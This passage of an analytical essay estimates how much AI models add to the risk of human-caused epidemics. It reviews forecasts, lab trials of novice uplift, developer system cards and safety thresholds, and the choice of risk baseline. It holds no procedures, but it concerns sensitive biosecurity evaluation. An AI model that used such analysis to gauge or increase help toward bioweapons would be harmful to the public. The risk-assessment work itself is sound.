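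The same objection applies to his doubling, which could be too high or too low. If AI also makes conventional attacks easier, people who might have tried to cause an epidemic may choose those instead. If news reports convince potential attackers that AI has made an epidemic achievable, the share who try could more than double. Governments would presumably also tighten controls after a failed attempt.

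Righetti responds by varying the assumptions and showing the effect. If AI raises only the laboratory success rate of science graduates, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their willingness to try rises, to one per million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. He suggests that future models should link the two factors formally. This would answer part of the objection, but researchers would still have to find out how strong the link is.

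### Why multiplying the medians gives the wrong answer

The expected deaths in the table don't seem to match its other figures. An annual chance of 0.15% multiplied by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 expected deaths, but the table lists 2,000. In the AI scenario, the same calculation gives about 26,000 instead of 14,000.

The 2.5 million is a mean, while the results are medians from the simulations. The mean and median of a skewed quantity can differ greatly. If an epidemic were equally likely to kill 100,000, 1 million or 10 million people, the median would be 1 million and the mean 3.7 million, because the worst case raises the mean.

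Righetti's range for deaths, 0.1 to 10 million, is skewed in the same way. If it is the 90% interval of a lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve), the median is 1 million (the square root of 0.1 × 10) and the mean is about 2.7 million. Multiplying 0.15% by the median gives 1,500, which is much closer to the reported 2,000. Rounding and the exact shape of his curves probably explain the remaining difference.

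Officials should read Righetti's figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths a year as medians of many simulated expectations. An expected number of deaths is normally a mean, since it has to include small chances of very large losses. If his results follow a lognormal curve, the means are about four times as high, or roughly 8,000 and 58,000 deaths a year. The added risk would then be about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000.

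The mean is the right number for comparing costs and benefits, but like the average for natural pandemics, it depends heavily on the extreme cases. When Righetti assumes in a second scenario that AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous pathogen, the annual chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but median expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000.

### What did the reviewers think?

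In March and April 2025, six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates for each factor. One of the experts was Rocco Casagrande, who co-wrote the Gryphon report on laboratory risk. The reviewers could also give a final estimate that differed from the model's result, based on everything they knew.

The median reviewer put the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.1% in the baseline (90% interval 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with the AI capabilities (0.1% to 3.3%). Expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year (100 to 68,000) to 8,000 (550 to 250,000). These results are close to Righetti's, though somewhat lower for the AI scenario. Some reviewers gave ranges for the same factor that did not overlap.

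The reviewers' agreement with Righetti is weaker evidence than it appears, because they had read a draft with his estimates and reasoning. People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Righetti acknowledges the problem and describes it as a trade-off for giving reviewers more information. He points out that participants in the July 2025 survey had no access to his estimates. But the survey and his model are not independent, because he co-wrote the study, he used its answers to set some of his factors, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the five superforecasters because of their good answers in it.

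The median expert reviewer, however, expected the AI capabilities to raise the number of capable people to about 350,000, roughly a third of Righetti's 981,000.

The six experts' medians also need careful interpretation. Their median for the annual chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. If epidemics became three times as frequent and no less deadly, expected deaths would triple too. A group's medians can be inconsistent with each other even if every member's answers are consistent, because each median can come from a different expert.

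### A newer survey

The institute has since asked a larger group a similar question, as part of a project about a laboratory trial of AI help. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They asked about a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage.

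The median forecast was again 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters saw the trial's results. Before they saw the results, the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

The survey also shows how forecasters turn uplift into risk. Parry and colleagues asked participants to imagine future trials in which different shares of novices with AI help succeeded at the main laboratory tasks:

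| Novices who succeed with AI help | Median forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The forecast risk roughly doubles when the success rate rises fivefold and roughly quadruples when it rises tenfold. The forecasts lie almost on a straight line, with each additional five percentage points of success adding about 0.1 percentage points of risk. That line implies that novices with a 5% success rate contribute about a third of the 0.3% risk, or 0.1 percentage points, and that the rest comes from sources their skill does not affect, such as accidents and state programmes.

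A third seems high for novices alone. Participants may have reasoned that an AI model good enough to help novices would help trained people too, which would make the line steeper. Even so, the survey is a useful warning against assuming that a fivefold uplift means a fivefold increase in risk.

The main results compare as follows:

| Forecast | Outcome | Without the capability | With it | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) |
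|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, experts (virology test) | Over 100,000 deaths, any human cause | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 | 1.2 |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters (virology test) | Same | 0.38% | 0.7% | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Parry and colleagues (25% of novices succeed, not 5%) | At least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage, any human cause | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Righetti | Over 10,000 deaths, lone attackers | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7 | 0.9 |
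| Righetti's reviewers | Same | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 | 0.5 |

The baselines are not very consistent with each other. Nearly all the epidemics in Righetti's model would kill more than 100,000 people, so the lone attackers in it would account for about half of the experts' 0.3%. That leaves about 0.15% for accidents, states and larger groups. But the evidence on laboratories suggests that accidents alone cause pandemics at a rate of a few tenths of a percent a year. Either the experts' total is too low, or at least one of the other estimates is too high.

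### Are the numbers worth having?

A forecast of 0.38% can seem more precise than it is. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because they present guesses as precise figures. They were writing about the risk of human extinction, which has no past cases, but epidemics from deliberate attacks have the same problem.

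Checking the forecasts later won't help much either. According to Righetti, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, has warned that comparing predictions of rare events with the past gives little indication of how accurate the predictions are. If 2028 passes without a human-caused epidemic, forecasters who said 0.005% and forecasters who said 1% will both seem to have been right. The participants did poorly on other predictions that are easier to check. They expected AI to take years longer to pass the virology test than it did and overestimated how much AI would help novices in the trial.

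Righetti accepts that some of the uncertainty may be impossible to remove. He argues that governments and AI companies have to make decisions anyway, and that a simple model shows which assumptions those decisions rest on. Someone who thinks his estimate of the share who try is ten times too high can change it in an online version of the model and see how the result changes, which they couldn't do with a purely verbal warning. He also follows earlier researchers in combining the numbers with written arguments.

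This is a good defence of the model as a way to organise a disagreement, but it doesn't make 0.15% or 1.05% accurate. As with spending on preparedness, the results are most useful when the decision would be the same across the whole plausible range. For example, the experts in the July 2025 survey expected safeguards to lower the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points in one scenario. If each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, that would save an expected 850 or more lives a year. Righetti values a life at $8.75 million, as US disaster officials do, so the benefit would be about $7.4 billion a year, or about $740 million if the experts overestimated the effect tenfold. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year is worth paying for in both cases. Whether one that costs $3 billion a year is worthwhile depends on which estimate is right, and these forecasts are not precise enough to settle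 that.

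## What do trials of AI help in biology show?

Trials can measure how many people could do laboratory work with AI help but not without it, a factor that forecasters otherwise have to guess. Righetti, for example, assumes in the main scenario that AI raises the share of science graduates who can do such work from about 1% to 11%. Researchers can test this assumption by giving people a safe task of similar difficulty and counting how many finish, and forecasters can then use the measured share instead.

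A trial of AI help needs a control group because some people succeed without AI. In the largest trial so far, 69% of novices with AI help and 55% of those without it learned to grow human cells, which the organisers had expected to be hard for untrained people. The estimated uplift from AI is therefore 14 percentage points.

The control group also needs ordinary internet access, because a person without AI would still have search engines, textbooks and videos. If the control group had no help, the trial would measure the combined value of AI and the internet, and so overstate the risk that AI adds.

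### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran that trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques. They worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

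The five tasks modelled stages of laboratory work with viruses. Participants received a goal for each task and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the groups were drawn. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

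The main outcome, which the team had registered in advance, was completion of three core tasks:

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P value of 0.759 means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would give the AI group at least four of the nine completions about 76% of the time. So the main result provides no evidence that AI helped.

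The other results are more favourable to AI. The difference in the last row is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though this comparison leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. The groups lost 13 and 12 people, so the omission probably doesn't explain the gap. The AI group also reached the goal for growing cells about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked.

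Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered. A modest benefit is the most likely reading, but the data are also compatible with no benefit.

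### What nine completions can rule out

For the three core tasks, the 95% interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it about two and a half times. A fivefold increase is very unlikely, at least for these models and these users. In percentage points, the interval runs from a drop of about 10 to a rise of about 7, so the models of mid-2025 probably did not produce the hypothetical ten-point rise in Righetti's scenario.

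The interval is wide because both rates are uncertain. The 6.6% success rate for novices without AI is based on only five completions, so the true rate could be lower. If it were 4%, five or more completions would still occur about one time in five, and if AI doubled that rate to 8%, the AI group would have four or fewer completions about a quarter of the time. The results are therefore compatible with a doubling. They would seem to rule one out if the rate without AI were exactly 6.6%, because a doubling would then produce four or fewer completions only 2% of the time.

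The team had planned for many more completions, assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed in the internet group, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%.

The setting also differed from a real attempt in several ways, some of which raised the success rates and some of which lowered them. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks, could not ask anyone for help, and earned an hourly wage whether or not they made progress, with a bonus for completing the programme. These conditions applied to both groups, so it is hard to tell whether they made the uplift look larger or smaller.

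### Bad advice or unpractised hands?

OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had already matched the best team of virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, but its effect in the laboratory was small. If novices failed because they lacked manual skill and practised judgement, which researchers call tacit knowledge, better models may not help them much, but they would help if the novices failed because the models' advice was wrong.

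*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents evidence that AI gave participants wrong advice. Researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed participants' conversations with AI and their notebooks for one of the core tasks. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right materials from a list and a method to go with them. AI should be at its best on this step because it is computer work.

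The original analysis had found that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials asked for the right ones. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 people used the right materials in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the manual stage was 41% (12/29). Dividing by all 56 gives 21%, which had made manual skill look like the main obstacle.

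The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers, so the others might have done worse than 41% even with good advice. If the rate did hold for all 60, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and answer poorly written questions better. Repeating the trial with current models could therefore well show more uplift.

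Manual skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people who had the right materials and method failed anyway. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. People who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells, and the group became less convinced over the eight weeks that AI was helping them.

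### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists what share of novices would complete the core tasks:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists, who know the work best. With only 17 virologists in the survey, the differences between the groups are not statistically significant, but the order was the same in most of the checks Parry and colleagues ran.

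The superforecasters were better at judging how hard the tasks were, but not at judging how much AI would help. Every group overestimated AI's effect. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' medians imply an increase of only a third.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% overall, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results best.

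A small reduction is reasonable, because a test of 2025 models provides limited information about 2028. The range of forecasts also narrowed considerably, but participants had seen one another's answers as well as the results, so some may have moved towards the group.

The forecasters expected novices with AI to have a success rate of only 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis showed how often the models had given wrong advice.

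### Why a fivefold uplift need not mean five times the risk

The same forecasters paired a fivefold uplift with roughly a doubling of the risk, which implies that only about a third of the risk depends on novices' skill. A simple formula extends this to other amounts of uplift. If *s* is the share that depends on novices' skill, and uplift multiplies their success rate by *k*, then

new risk / old risk = 1 + *s* × (*k* − 1)

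With the pooled uplift of 1.42 and *s* set to a third, the formula gives a ratio of 1.14, which would raise a risk of 0.3% a year to 0.34%. The ends of the uplift's interval, 0.74 and 2.62, would give 0.27% and 0.46%. The calculation assumes that success at the trial's tasks can stand in for success in a real attempt, which nobody has shown.

If obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the police, stop the same share of attempts with and without AI, they lower the risk but not the ratio. The ratio falls only if the people AI newly enables differ from those who were already able, for instance by being less likely to try, as Righetti assumes.

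Risk could also rise by more than the uplift on any single task. If an attempt had three independent stages and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, the overall chance would rise 2.9-fold (1.42³). The Active Site data show no sign of this, with a modelled uplift of 1.32 for all three core tasks together (interval 0.69 to 2.35). This is probably because the tasks were not independent, since someone who does well at one tends to do well at the next.

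### Larger gains on a computer

AI helped novices far more in a study that involved no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

Accuracy rose about three and a half times, which is a large effect. The study's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer. Its 95% interval, from 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

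On the Virology Capabilities Test, which was used in the July 2025 forecasts, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it. Experts without AI scored 22%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On most of the tests, AI models did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were often discarding or spoiling good answers.

The exception to the uplift was a long virology problem on which the AI group scored 53% and the control group 58%. The organisers had given both groups the key research paper, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed much of AI's advantage. If so, AI helps novices largely by finding the right information. But some models refused to answer, and the participants' instructions lacked a required part, so the result is not very reliable.

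Both studies used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain why only one found a large uplift. The obvious difference is that answering questions on a screen requires no manual work. The computer study could also detect an effect more easily, because each person in its smaller group of ten answered many questions. However, ten people are a narrow basis for conclusions about novices in general.

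An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, did involve manual work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine three-day procedure. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without had succeeded.

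If AI had no effect, chance would produce a first-attempt lead at least that large about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which made success easier in both groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that a good test should be too hard for nearly everyone in the control group. The Active Site trial shows that this is not enough, because its core tasks were so hard that the AI group failed too.

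### Would help to experts matter more?

One objection to all these trials is that novices are the wrong people to study. Some known attackers had training, such as the government scientist blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters and the Aum Shinrikyo members with graduate degrees. Trained people can also ask better questions and recognise wrong answers, so they should benefit from a new model before novices do. A company that waits for a trial to show that a model helps novices could therefore recognise the risk years late.

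The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose a country has 300 million people, of whom 200,000 are biologists with doctorates, and that one person in a million in each group wants to cause an epidemic. This makes 300 dangerous novices and 0.2 dangerous biologists. Novices would add as much risk as biologists if their success rate were 1/1,500 of the biologists' rate.

Experts also have less room to improve at work they can already do. If 60% of experts and 1% of novices can complete a task, perfect advice could raise the novices' success rate a hundredfold but the experts' by only two-thirds. Helping experts is more worrying when the work is something no one can yet do, such as designing a pathogen worse than existing ones. Novice uplift therefore mainly affects how often epidemics happen, while expert uplift mainly affects how many people they kill, as in Righetti's scenario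 with a more dangerous pathogen.

Forecasters need both kinds of trial, because the objection is right about timing and the reply is right about numbers. So far, the evidence on experts comes from written work. In a 2024 trial by OpenAI with 50 biologists and 50 students, AI raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic reported a clearer result in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of the model. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although even their best plans were not fully workable.

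By mid-2026, no published trial had measured how much AI helps trained biologists in a laboratory. Some indirect evidence suggests that it would help them less there than on written tasks. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

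Experts are harder to study than novices because they are difficult to recruit and a graduate three years into a career isn't comparable to a professor with twenty years of practice. A trial could address this by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it, in random order, so that each serves as their own control.

### What do tests of the newest models show?

Companies have since replaced all the models tested in these trials. Evidence on the newer models comes mainly from system cards, and it points to more uplift than Active Site found. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 added that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. The company concluded, with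 some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.

These judgements concern what the model can do, not what the public can get from it. Anthropic releases the same model in two versions, and the public version has strong biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Only approved organisations can use the Mythos version. A forecaster who considered the model's capability but ignored these safeguards would overstate the risk from the public version.

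The newest results come from teams of experts who had 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on one of two difficult problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth metals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main findings from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for work done with the company's Opus 5.5 model. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

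If the graders are right, the model made the teams about seven times as fast, counting 16 hours as two working days. But the graders had to judge what would have happened without AI, which is what a control group measures. Experts judged this badly for the Active Site trial. They overestimated how many novices would complete the core tasks without AI, and the organisers underestimated how many would succeed at growing cells without it.

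The plans were produced quickly, but they weren't good. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2, like its predecessors, could not replace rare experts. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that this kind of test would give advance warning of a model that could replace them.

Part of the difficulty is that some tests are slow. In an outside review of the finding for Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points out that Anthropic depends on tests that require a lot of human work. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a quicker test, described in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, with 100 tasks in which AI interprets raw data from routine experiments. This test can be repeated for every new model, but it doesn't measure whether a person using that model succeeds in the laboratory.

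Only trials with people can measure that, and they take longer than companies usually allow between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out during the Active Site trial, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and employs Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests in between. If a trial showed that a released model's safeguards were too weak, the company could strengthen them, but only if it still controlled the model. For a model with public weights, the trial would have to come before release.

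## Which baseline is the right comparison, and would a rise be visible?

Suppose an AI capability adds 1.2 percentage points a year to the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. This is the difference between the experts' two median forecasts in the July 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, and it means one more such epidemic every 83 years on average. Whether that sounds like a lot depends on the comparison:

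| Baseline | Size | Added risk as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded epidemic events | 200 a year | 0.006% |
| Severe natural pandemic | 2–3% a year | 40–60% |
| Human-caused epidemic | 0.3% a year | 400% |

The added risk is the same number in each row, but it looks negligible in the first, substantial in the second and overwhelming in the third. An AI company could truthfully say that its model adds one epidemic for every 16,700 events that agencies record anyway, and a critic could reply, also truthfully, that the model makes human-caused epidemics five times as likely.

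### Which comparison suits which decision?

The count of 200 events can help WHO decide how many surveillance analysts it needs, and one more event every 83 years makes no difference to that decision. But the count is useless for judging how serious the added risk is, because most of the outbreaks in it stay local, and even thousands of them don't make an epidemic with 100,000 deaths any less serious.

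The natural risk is a suitable baseline for decisions about measures that work whatever a pandemic's origin, such as vaccine factories and spare hospital beds. If the annual chance of a severe pandemic rises from 2.5% to about 3.7%, a programme that prevents a fixed share of the losses becomes worth almost 50% more.

That calculation assumes that the added epidemics would be as deadly as the natural ones, and they may not be. The 2% to 3% is for pandemics at least as deadly as COVID-19, while the survey's threshold was 100,000 deaths. All five pandemics since 1918 killed more than 100,000 people, so a fairer natural baseline is 4.6% a year, and the added risk is about a quarter of that.

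The added risk is a much smaller share of the baseline when measured in expected deaths. Righetti uses a mean of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, so the added risk comes to 30,000 expected deaths a year. That is about 1% of the 2.5 million a year in the simulations by Madhav and colleagues. But most of the simulated deaths come from years with more than 50 million deaths, and Righetti's range for a single epidemic ends at 10 million. The share is therefore small partly because he chose to leave out the worst cases.

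The human-caused baseline suits people who work on causes, such as police, laboratory inspectors and companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. After a fivefold rise, precautions designed for the old risk would probably be too weak. But this baseline is the least certain of the three. In the newer survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%. Adding 1.2 percentage points would multiply the risk by 241 at the low end of that range and by 2.2 at the high end.

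### Does a large natural risk excuse an added one?

The size of the natural risk has almost no bearing on whether a safeguard against human-caused epidemics is worth its cost. Regulators likewise don't accept faulty brakes in cars because heart disease kills far more people. If there were no natural pandemics, a safeguard that removed the 1.2 points would lower the chance of a bad year by 1.2 points. With a natural risk of 2.5% a year, it would lower that chance by 1.17 points, and with a natural risk of 10%, by 1.08 points. It would prevent the same expected number of human-caused deaths in all three cases.

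There are two better arguments for bringing natural risk into the decision, and the first is that money is limited. If a health ministry can save more lives by spending $100 million on vaccines than on AI safeguards, it should buy the vaccines first. But this compares what each measure achieves per dollar, and a smaller risk can easily be cheaper to reduce. AI companies also pay for most of their own safeguards, so that money wouldn't otherwise go to vaccines.

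The other argument is that AI may reduce natural risk. Airfinity estimated that having vaccines within 100 days would cut the annual chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 from 3.2% to 0.8%. If AI accounted for half of that reduction, it would lower the annual chance by 1.2 percentage points, which would cancel the added risk in this example.

This would be a strong argument against giving up AI in biology altogether, but hardly anyone has to make that choice. The experts in the July 2025 survey expected two sets of safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk in one scenario, and vaccine researchers could keep using AI under those safeguards. The reduction in risk should be weighed against the research that safeguards slow down or block. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to explain in regular Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify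 their risks. That explanation is convincing only if it counts the benefits that stronger safeguards would take away.

Releasing a model is also someone's decision, unlike a bat virus infecting a farmer, and most of the people who would bear the added risk have no say in that decision.

### How small steps add up

The discussion so far assumes a comparison between a world with the AI capability and one without it. In practice, evaluators often compare a new model with the tools people already have, including the previous model, so that baseline rises with each release.

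Suppose the risk of a human-caused epidemic starts at 0.3%, and ten successive models each raise it by 17.5% of its previous level. The first adds 0.05 percentage points and the tenth about 0.22. A company that acts only when a single model raises the risk by at least 50% would never act, even though the risk would have risen to 1.5% (0.3% × 1.175^10).

Trials would also miss the individual steps. If novices' success rate at a laboratory task rose in the same proportion with each model, the first step would be from 5% to 5.9%, and a trial would need more than 8,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting the difference between the tenth model (25%) and the original tools (5%) would take only about 40 people per group. Ten ordinary-sized trials, each comparing a model with its predecessor, could therefore all show no significant uplift even though the total uplift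 was fivefold.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the biological abilities of OpenAI's latest flagship model showed mixed changes from earlier models "rather than a distinct step change". Those earlier models were already very capable, so the lack of a step change does not mean that the new model adds little risk overall.

### The case for each kind of baseline

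A fixed reference date, such as 2021, prevents this. Assessors then count all the risk AI has added since that date, and no company can lower the standard for its next model by releasing the current one.

A fixed date has its own problems, which grow with time. A trial in 2026 can't give its control group the internet of 2021, because search engines now show AI-written answers and many web pages contain AI-written text. Other things have also changed since 2021, including laboratory methods and the checks on people who order biological materials, which makes it harder to tell how much of any change is due to AI.

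The case for a current baseline is that decisions can affect only what happens next. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that a model with public weights should be judged by how much risk it adds beyond existing technology, such as web search and models with private weights. They found that most research on misuse had not measured this. Their argument is a valid criticism of studies that count every dangerous-sounding answer as a new danger, even if a library book contains the same answer. It also holds for a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equally capable one.

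However, every company can use the same reasoning to excuse itself. Suppose five companies release equally capable models in the same month, and together these models raise the risk by 1.2 points. Each company can say that its own release added nothing, because the other four would have provided the same help anyway. If all five claims are accepted, the companies' contributions sum to zero even though the risk rose by 1.2 points.

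The baseline should be the world as it would be if the decision-maker had chosen differently, so it depends on who is deciding. One company can withhold one model, so a current baseline shows what its choice would change. A government can set rules for all five models and so remove the full 1.2 points, so it needs a baseline from before any of them existed. Evaluators could report both the risk a model adds to the current baseline and the total added by all five, because the right response to a model that adds little depends on how large the total is.

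### What AI developers use

The three leading American developers publish their own rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. The main documents are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's policy (version 3.4, July 2026), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind. OpenAI also wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with laws in California and the European Union.

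| Document | Baseline for biological help | Level of harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Tools available in 2021 | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Tools available in 2021 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident |
| Anthropic, new weapons | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | At least comparable to COVID-19 |
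| Google | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

The companies use different fixed baselines. OpenAI's and Google's exclude chatbots like ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022. Anthropic's includes the models of 2023, so any help those models already gave doesn't count. This baseline applies only to weapons that nobody has made before. For known weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, and gives no reference year.

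The levels of harm differ even more. An attack that killed 60 people would count under one of OpenAI's documents but not the other. OpenAI acknowledges in the governance framework that the two may define catastrophic risk differently, because one follows the law and the other follows OpenAI's own view of the most serious risks. The epidemic in the July 2025 survey, with 100,000 deaths, would easily qualify as severe for OpenAI but would kill far fewer people than COVID-19 did.

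None of these thresholds includes an annual probability. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, and the company would have to treat any model that crossed it the same way, whether the help raised the annual risk by 1.2 percentage points or by 0.012. Forecasts like those in the July 2025 survey do include estimates of annual probability.

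### Is severe harm still $100 billion?

Righetti compares his results with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which he gives as $100 billion. His main AI scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. At $8.75 million per life, this comes to $105 billion, slightly above the threshold.

OpenAI still defines severe harm partly by economic damage, but the amount in its April 2025 framework is "hundreds of billions of dollars". Constantin (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing thresholds and linked to the 2025 update. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has separate sections on the High and Critical levels for biology, which are the levels in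 the 2025 framework.

OpenAI's definition describes the size of a harm, while Righetti's $105 billion is an average over many years, most of them without any attack, so comparing the two doesn't show that his scenario meets the definition. He is still right that it does, because every epidemic in his model kills more than 10,000 people. Such an epidemic would be severe on the number of deaths alone, even if it were extremely unlikely.

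### Fixed for the alarm, moving for the response

All three companies also allow for a changing baseline when they choose safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly capable system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the other developer.

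The last of these conditions is weak. If a careless competitor blocks half of all dangerous requests, a company that used to block 99% could drop to 60% and still be more protective than the competitor. The condition on overall risk is the one that matters, but ten changes that are each too small to count as meaningful under it can add up to a large one.

Google considers other companies' models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that if similar models are already public with few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk.

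Anthropic has moved furthest in this direction. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy set out the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the world may be less safe.

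This is a serious argument, but any of the five companies in the example above could use it, so all five could continue. Anthropic's policy offers some protection against this. The company must say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models make its own contribution small. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. These rules keep the total risk visible but do not limit it.

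### What governments use

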